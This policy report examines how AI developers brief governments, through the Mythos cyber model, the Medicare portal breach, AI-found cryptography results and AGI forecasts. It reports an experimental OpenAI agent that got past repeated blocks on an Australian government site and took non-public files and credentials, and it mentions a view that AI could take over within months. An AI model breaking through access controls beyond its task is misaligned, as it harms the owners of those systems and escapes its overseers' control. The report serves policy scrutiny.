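- On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House. Both sides issued statements calling the meeting productive. Curi learned from unnamed sources that he had met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff.
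- Later that month Curi reported for Axios, on the word of two unnamed sources, that CISA had no access to the model although some other agencies were using it. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment.

CISA had therefore probably heard about Mythos from Anthropic but had not been able to try it. In a briefing, officials hear the developer's account of its own tests and can ask questions, but they can't discover anything the developer missed or left out. With access to the model, an agency's own staff can choose the tasks, count the successes and see how much skill an attacker would need. After a briefing alone, CISA could only pass on a general warning. With access, it could have tried Mythos on the kind of control software that power stations use, for example, and told the stations' operators which flaws to fix first.

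Parts of the US government could probably check Anthropic's claims. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos, and Curi's sources reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, was using it. Either agency could have shared its results with CISA, but there is no public evidence on whether they did. According to the Miami Herald, the Treasury was still seeking access on 17 April, ten days after Treasury Secretary Bessent had warned the banks, while JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were already testing the model.

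Nobody has publicly explained why CISA went without access. It had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director had just told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Curi could not establish whether these limits slowed the agency down. They would have mattered either way, because access is of little use without staff free to run the tests.

Anthropic was also in court against the Pentagon. The military had wanted the company's software to be available for "all lawful uses", but Amodei had insisted on limits for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that would bar it from defence work, and President Trump told every agency to stop using its products. A court blocked that wider ban in March. In the week of the bank meeting, an appeals court refused for the time being to suspend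 the Pentagon's designation. When agencies wanted to test Mythos in April, Trump had already told them to stop using Anthropic's products.

It is hard to show that this dispute kept the model from any particular agency. Even the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos. The dispute more clearly made access a matter for the White House. A Trump adviser told Curi that the "drama" had pushed the question up to Wiles, and another source said both sides tried to keep the Pentagon fight out of the talks.

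The dispute also gave some officials a reason to doubt the warning. One complained to Curi that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". An official who suspects a sales pitch could settle the question with a test by the government's own staff, but not by attending another briefing.

The reason for the limited release is a little unclear. Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", which suggests an arrangement with the government. Anthropic presented the limited release as its own precaution. Both may be true, but if there was an agreement, outsiders don't know what would have ended it.

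### The Australian Medicare portal, June to October 2026

Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up statistics on health spending. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. On 18 June, after the website repeatedly blocked its requests, the model got round the restrictions and opened non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave this date in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) and said there was no evidence that anyone's personal information had been affected.

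This case is much better documented than the Mythos briefings. Besides Albanese's transcript, there is a public apology from OpenAI and officials' correspondence, which the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out a timeline from that correspondence.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach when it happened. It began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face breach in July, and its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not raise the Medicare breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays Guardian Australia. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it by then.

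At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and took the site offline. The minister's advisers heard on 17 September and the prime minister's office on 19 September. Prime Minister Albanese told the public on 24 September.

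| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 18 June to 12 August | 55 |
| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |
| Total | 18 June to 24 September | 98 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives OpenAI's delay as 84 days, which is the sum of the first two stages. That count mixes the two countries' dates, because it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in. The delay was 83 days if both dates come from the same country. TechRadar also puts OpenAI's discovery on 11 August, which would make the first stage one day shorter and the second one day longer.

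A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only part of the delay. Under an Australian 72-hour rule like New York's, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, provided the breach counted as an incident. Only better monitoring, at OpenAI or Services Australia, could have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

The government took another nine days to tell its own leaders. OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it as one by checking that the flaw was real and repairing it. That was reasonable for a software fault, but it meant nobody thought to call Australia's AI Safety Institute. On 19 September a representative of Gallagher's office asked whether the agency had contacted the institute and suggested doing so, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

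Officials also depended on OpenAI to tell them what the agent had done. In its email, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (login details). Civil servants repeated this assurance in a written submission for their minister on 18 September. But *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI's apology of 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to the text reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime.

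Something similar happened with three other health and crime statistics sites that the agents had visited. On 24 September Marles said that the agents had behaved there as a member of the public might (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe*, 2026). Four days later OpenAI disclosed that its model had tried and failed to get past access controls at one of these agencies and had obtained configuration data and logs from another. Gallagher said that officials did not clearly understand the agent's actions until a technical briefing with the company on 22 September (National Herald, *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*). Ministers were reassuring the public only two days after that briefing, while a forensic investigation was still under way.

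The government had its own reasons for keeping quiet. On 18 September, the day after OpenAI disclosed incidents elsewhere, Gallagher's staff worried that the company would publish the Australian one too. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". Albanese said the government had waited because it needed to establish the facts.

OpenAI gave almost the same explanation for its own delay when Parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned it in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to attend and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected, and had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He promised immediate notification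 in future.

More worryingly, Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia learned of the break-in to its own computers only because OpenAI, the company responsible, went looking and then told it. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It is not known how quickly OpenAI told the others.

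The government was considering a duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome one. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company had looked for similar cases in Australian government systems and found none, and that it would report one within days or sooner. The committee could not check the search result, and it would learn whether Anthropic reported promptly only if a case arose.

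### Cryptography, November and December 2026

Post-quantum cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that experts believe are too hard for both today's computers and large quantum computers. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break common encryption, but spies can copy encrypted data now and read it once such a machine exists.

The United States was already moving to quantum-resistant algorithms before the events of that winter. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, set the policy for federal systems, and on 1 October NSA (2026) announced measures for national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for those networks have to use quantum-resistant algorithms. The NSA therefore had reason to press suppliers in December even if no AI company had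 discovered anything.

#### Anthropic's published papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the many-dimensional mathematical structures behind two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Unreleased Claude models had found the results. The main result is a method that a quantum computer could use to solve some of the underlying problems faster than with any known method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is much slower than existing attacks. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) cites independent researchers who calculated that the quantum computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. Anthropic still rated the two standards among the strongest available, but said it had become less confident in their long-term security.

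Anthropic handled the first part of this disclosure carefully. It gave its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, and showed drafts to the US government before publishing. Experts had two weeks to read the mathematics before the papers came out, and a panel of 21 researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had an assessment ready by then. The panel estimated that breaking today's standards with this method would take a number of operations at least 302 digits long. It advised everyone to keep adopting post-quantum cryptography and expected the attack to improve.

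Communication with the public went less well. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) traces the alarm to the weekend before publication. On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday an Anthropic engineer linked to the review group's website without explanation, and people began to speculate that AI had broken the world's encryption. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, reassured cryptocurrency owners himself. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes him later asking why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle".

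#### The undisclosed findings

On Wednesday 2 December, in what may have been a separate matter, three US agencies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies were the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that they did not identify the cryptography. After assessing the matter with the companies, the agencies had concluded that the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

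It is unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers, which were two days old. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, found no confirmation that they did and gave two reasons for doubt. The NSA had referred to "frontier SI companies" in the plural, and it had left the lattice-based standards unchanged in its guidance. A remark by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, also suggests that more was to come. "Yes, we were briefed on something," he wrote, adding that he couldn't yet give all the details, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Anthropic's papers were already public, so he would have had little reason to keep them secret. The agencies could still have had the lattice results in mind along with others.

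#### Two messages on one day

Also on 2 December, the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms. In its press release, it described the AI discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as a "significant threat". The agency also said publicly that day that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread.

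The two messages are compatible. The joint statement was mainly about whether encryption was failing now. The NSA's guidance covered how soon operators of military and classified networks should replace their equipment. They may keep that equipment for years, and adversaries are already storing what they intercept. But few people outside those networks would have known which message was meant for them.

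In its new guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites and cryptocurrencies. As Matishak and Martin explain, the NSA never said that anyone had broken these methods, and it had never approved any of them for national security systems. A bank that used one of them could easily miss both points. The algorithms the NSA wanted everyone to adopt included the two whose mathematics Anthropic had just questioned. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the guidance to Anthropic's papers, while Matishak and Martin left the connection open.

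Even specialist reporters gave different deadlines. Otto wrote that the June order had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin wrote that agencies had until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

By 3 December, the press was covering the confusion. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still thought businesses should change their algorithms quickly. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had distinguished more clearly between audiences, asking organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and recommending a "measured approach" for most others.

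There are good reasons to withhold details of a real weakness, and security researchers normally tell the people who can repair a flaw before they tell everyone else. But a hospital or a small bank then has to decide how much to spend based on a warning that does not name the algorithm at risk. Outsiders also don't know how long the companies held their findings before telling the government, so a calculation like the one for Medicare is impossible.

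Governments may be better placed to check this kind of discovery than any other in the three cases, because a mathematician who has a proof can examine it without access to the model that produced it. But security engineer Keegan Ryan pointed out in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* that such findings are hard to verify because the quantum computers they concern do not exist yet. It isn't public whether the agencies received proofs of the undisclosed discoveries or only descriptions.

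### The cases compared

Three cases can't show how well developers usually inform governments. These cases all became public, so they could miss warnings that companies gave quietly and well, and incidents that companies never reported. Only two governments feature in any detail, and all the cases concern computer security, where agencies and researchers have long practice in reporting flaws. A company that found its model could help make a biological weapon would deal with different officials, who might have no established way to receive such a report.

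The cases aren't a sound basis for ranking the companies either. Anthropic told officials about Mythos before release, while OpenAI took almost three months to report the Medicare breach. But Anthropic was describing what its product could do, while OpenAI was admitting a fault, which any company has less reason to report promptly.

| | Mythos | Medicare portal | Undisclosed cryptography findings | Anthropic's lattice papers |
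|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers knew | The model could find and exploit serious flaws in common software | An agent had opened non-public government files | Discoveries affected some cryptography in use | A theoretical attack existed but was useless at real key sizes |
| Whom they told, and when | Senior US officials, reportedly including CISA and CAISI staff, before the limited release | Services Australia, through a public inbox, on 10 September | US agencies, on an unknown date before 2 December | Cryptographers on 16 November; the US government before publication |
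| What government could verify | CAISI and the NSA reportedly had the model; CISA did not, and the Treasury was still seeking it on 17 April | The weakness itself, within five days; the agent's actions largely through OpenAI | Unclear; agencies made their assessment with the companies | The mathematics, from drafts |
| What government did | Warned banks and negotiated wider access | Closed the portal, set up a taskforce and questioned OpenAI in Parliament | Reassured the public and urged faster migration | Left the lattice-based standards in place |
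| What the public learned | The model's existence on 7 April; the bank meeting from the press two days later | The main facts on 24 September; officials' correspondence on 23 November | That there were discoveries, but not which systems they affected | The full papers on 30 November, after days of rumour |

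## How far can officials rely on forecasts of AGI?

Testing and briefings can show officials what today's models do. To decide whether to spend two years building a laboratory or passing a law, officials also need some idea of what models will do by the time the work is done. Forecasts of when AGI, or something close to it, will arrive range from 2027 to the 2080s. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology, and partly because they use different definitions and make different assumptions about whether anyone will slow development down.

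### The evidence behind a forecast

Officials usually see a trend extended into the future, a survey of experts, or a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024, so a forecast that extends the trend depends on which rate the forecaster chooses.

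The measured rate of progress also depends on the tasks used to test the models. METR tracks how quickly the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles. When it enlarged its set of test tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated task length fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5, although the models had not changed.

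Some doublings of an AI time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the easy stretch may overstate how fast horizons will grow afterwards.

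Surveys have other weaknesses. In a 2023 survey cited by Negele and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave "high-level machine intelligence" roughly a 25 per cent chance of arriving by the early 2030s and 50 per cent by the 2040s. But the researchers gave inconsistent answers, and near-term progress had repeatedly surprised them. Summaries of forecasts also depend on which forecasts they include. A 2023 review for the research group Epoch AI put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at about 8 per cent when it combined forecasts from explicit mathematical models, and at about 25 per cent when it combined people's judgements.

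Benchmark scores mostly cover work that a computer can mark, so they are less solid than they look. Developers can train a model on code and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder where success is vague or slow to show. METR's November 2026 update included some tasks where success is harder to judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

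Some benchmarks contain mistakes. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular software test. It found that at least 59 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

### When will AI manage a month's work?

METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If a model had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, when would the horizon reach a working month, or 167 hours?

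The second figure is about 10.4 times the first, so reaching it takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4). The date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Days for 3.4 doublings | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | About 300 | About January 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | About 445 | Mid-2027 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | About 665 | About January 2028 |

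All three rates come from the same METR publication, and they put the date anywhere within a year. The starting point is also uncertain. If the true horizon in March was 8 hours, each date would be one doubling later, which is three months at the fast rate and six and a half months at the slow one.

In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long those would take people instead of timing anyone. The best models were also close to completing every task, which makes it hard to tell one strong model from another. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a 95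 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month.

METR has since added much longer tasks, which should help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

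Even a reliable reading of 167 hours, a working month, would not mean that AGI had arrived, because at 50 per cent success the model would still fail about half of tasks that long, and someone would have to check which. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success but only about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. If the 80 per cent horizon doubles at the same rates, it will reach a working month, 7.2 doublings away, in late 2027 or late 2029.

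The tasks are also mostly software tasks with clear instructions, while AGI, as RAND Europe defines it, covers most economically useful cognitive work. Even for software, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, considers it unclear what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. In April 2026 one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his estimate of the required horizon (at 80 per cent success) from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

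### The forecasts side by side

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts have changed a lot this year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forward the date by which a company would rather lay off its programmers than give up AI coding. The median forecasts became more than a year earlier, with Kokotajlo's now mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's mid-2030. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and fire every human researcher than have the world's best human team and no AI.

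The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It surveyed a panel of experts in April and May, as well as "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting competitions. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and revise their predictions, fall in between.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would arrive | Condition | When |
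|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | The same | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", a lower standard than AGI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including general robotics | None | October 2032 |
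| Negele and colleagues | December 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work | None; "one plausible scenario" | 2030 to 2040, or earlier |
| FRI panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |

Officials can easily overlook the conditions attached to a forecast. FRI's experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Their median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, so the panel gave AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of arriving by 2050. Telling a minister that "experts expect AGI in 2050" therefore overstates the forecast.

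Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Officials are among the few people who could slow it, so they shouldn't treat the forecast as a prediction of what will happen whatever they do.

Some sceptics think these tables measure progress on an approach that will not lead to AGI. Yann LeCun considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, time horizons could keep doubling for years without producing AGI, and its arrival would depend on an invention that nobody can predict from such trends. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed in September that OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI (Expansión, *AGI has arrived*, 2026).

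Sceptics have sometimes been too quick to say that AI progress has stalled. Negele and colleagues cite Marcus in connection with the claim, made after GPT-5's release in 2025, that AI was hitting a wall. They point out that GPT-5's scores on several widely used benchmarks were in line with the existing trend. But sceptics who wrongly predict benchmark scores can still be right that the benchmarks leave out something essential.

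### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The November forecasts moved mainly because of METR's 11-week study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If each generation of models helps to build the next one faster, extending the old trend will give dates that are too late.

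In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure is much larger than 1.9, but people may overrate how much a tool helps them, and even staff who work much faster have to wait for experiments to finish.

Officials and other outsiders also can't check all of METR's reasoning. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration of AI R&D, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

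Data from other companies suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real work was messier than benchmark tasks, and AI could finish only far shorter tasks. The length of OpenAI's internal research tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would suggest. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had not published figures of the same quality.

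METR and Naam may both be right, because they studied different companies and a model's test scores can rise faster than its usefulness in an office. Similar figures from Anthropic on real tasks would do more to settle the disagreement than another survey.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi responded to METR's findings by putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

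### How past forecasts fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI itself, but many nearer predictions have come due.

Several forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as thezvi recalls. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus put general AI about 50 years away; by late 2024, it had moved up to 2031, according to Negele and colleagues. It has since moved about a year later.

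*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on some measures and slower progress on another. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they raised to 75 per cent in July. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but as far as they could tell this had not happened. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than the scenario predicted.

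In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from roughly 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, counts this forecast as largely correct, since the leading models scored around 80 per cent and Mythos later reached 93. Predicting a test score a year ahead is easier than predicting what the score will mean for an economy. OpenAI's audit also casts some doubt on even this success.

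The AI Futures Project's August forecast is a warning about false confidence. The group used three methods to estimate when AI could replace programmers, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up coding, and AI companies' revenue. The answers were similar, which the group took as a "somewhat encouraging sign". Less than three months later, METR published its findings. Even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR reported by November at less than 4 per cent. The three methods shared many assumptions, and the same few people had guessed the inputs to all of them. They checked for bias, but said they might have steered towards their existing views without noticing.

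### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes it as AI capabilities advancing faster than the evidence policymakers would like to have. Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, the damage may already be done or there may be too little time left to put a measure in place.

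METR's work at Anthropic shows that independent evidence of AI speeding up AI research can come about a year after the speedup begins. The speedup there began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate in November 2026. If a ministry had decided to recruit more evaluators only after such a finding, and recruiting took a year, its new staff would start in late 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to have an AI that outperforms their own researchers by then.

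Acting early also has risks. A government that had treated *AI 2027* as a timetable in 2025 might have bought equipment or passed rules for systems that were still some way off. Officials who raise an alarm too soon may also find it harder to be taken seriously the next time. Negele and colleagues warn that both premature investment and a failure to secure access to AI could be very costly for Europe.

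More research doesn't always resolve the dilemma, because the models change while researchers study them. But how much evidence officials need depends on how easily they can reverse a measure. A government can cancel a contract for extra evaluators if progress stalls, whereas a law that bans a whole class of models is harder to undo and needs stronger evidence. Officials can also make plans that don't depend on when AGI arrives.

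### Hacking ability as an early sign

Officials could shorten the wait by watching an ability that appears early. The World Economic Forum has a council on AGI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI safety institute. The forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* page summarises a July 2026 paper in which the council proposed treating cyber capability as an early indicator, arguing that frontier abilities may become visible in cybersecurity before they show up in benchmarks.

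A hacking attempt either gets into a system or doesn't, so developers can train models on it and evaluators can count successes without much argument. The targets can be real software rather than software written for a test. Frontier Model Forum describes steady progress since a 2024 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which an AI agent found and fixed a flaw in a widely used database program without help. Many governments also have cyber agencies that can judge a claim like the one Anthropic made about Mythos in April, if they get access to the model.

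The indicator's weakness has the same cause. Hacking is the kind of checkable work at which AI improves fastest, so a model could be excellent at breaking into computer networks but poor at choosing a research question or running a department. A jump in cyber ability is a reason to protect power stations and hospitals immediately, but it is much weaker evidence that AGI is near. To assess that, officials should also look at models' judgement. METR's test in which models design evaluations would be a sensible addition, since no model had produced designs that METR's own staff chose to use by November 2026.

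### How to brief a minister on uncertainty

Forecasts often lose their qualifications before they reach decision-makers. At the launch of the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, even its lead author overstated the result on loss of control, so a civil servant summarising six forecasts on one page needs to be careful to keep the qualifications.

A useful briefing states what is expected to arrive, by when, with what probability and under what conditions. Ursula von der Leyen's 2025 remark that AI would approach human reasoning "next year" does not meet this standard. Although 2026 is almost over, nobody can say whether she was right, because "approach" is too vague.

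A better version, using the forecasts above, might read: "If nobody slows development, one group of forecasters gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. A broader panel, surveyed before the latest evidence, gave a roughly 40 per cent chance that AI will outperform nearly all professionals at desk work by 2050." This is harder to quote than a single year, but it shows the minister that informed people disagree by decades. Averaging the two forecasts into a date in the late 2030s would hide that disagreement.

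Forecasts are also more useful when they explain where their numbers come from. In August Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought his own model overconfident, so he lowered its estimate of the chance that AI could replace programmers by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent, partly to allow for things the model left out. The adjustment was reasonable, but a minister should know that the final figure is a person's judgement and not the output of a calculation.

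The briefing should also name the observations that would change the forecast, so that officials can update it without commissioning a new one. On the evidence from November, three would matter a great deal:

- OpenAI's horizon on real internal tasks, at 80 per cent success, starts to grow as fast as METR's trend.
- An independent investigator finds a similar acceleration at a second developer, with the analysis of bottlenecks open to governments.
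- METR's staff begin to find AI-designed evaluations useful.

If a year passed without any of the indicators appearing, that would be a reason to move the forecast dates later. Someone in the ministry needs to write the indicators down beforehand and check them on a fixed day, because otherwise officials will tend to notice the results that fit what they already believe.

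## Can officials trust what developers tell them?

Frontier developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they also sell those models, lobby on the laws that will govern them and compete for government contracts. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, and that a planned public share sale could value the company at up to $1 trillion. Anthropic's revenue reportedly rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in about five months. A company in this position has a conflict of interest whenever it briefs a minister, even if its representatives are honest.

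### How a company's account can mislead

A developer may overstate what its models can do, because capable models attract investors, customers and political attention. It can do this without lying. A minister who heard only how productive Anthropic's staff felt, and not METR's much lower measure of progress, would overestimate how much AI was speeding up research.

A developer may also understate risk to avoid restrictions or keep customers. OpenAI's first statement to Australia about login details in the Medicare breach is the clearest recent example of a reassurance that turned out to be wrong, although the error doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to understate the risk.

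The evidence is strongest on timing. OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about both the Medicare breach and the hacked German website. It said it delayed in the Medicare case because it wanted to understand more first. That is plausible, but an official can't tell from outside whether a company is still investigating or is waiting for a better moment, such as the week after a product launch.

Officials can compare what a developer tells different audiences. Discounting everything it says won't correct for its interests, because a company can have reasons both to exaggerate what its models can do and to play it down. If a developer tells investors that its model will replace analysts but tells a regulator that the model is only an assistant, one of those audiences has a misleading picture. OpenAI's share prospectus, when it comes, will be useful for this comparison because investors can sue over false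 statements in it.

### The case that AGI talk serves the industry

Some critics think officials should distrust the whole subject of AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that developers constantly claim AGI is months or weeks away and have made this claim central to how they attract investment. The claim also affects policy, because a government seems to gain nothing by restraining its own developers if AGI is inevitable and another company will build it anyway. In *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe the fanfare around AI as marketing.

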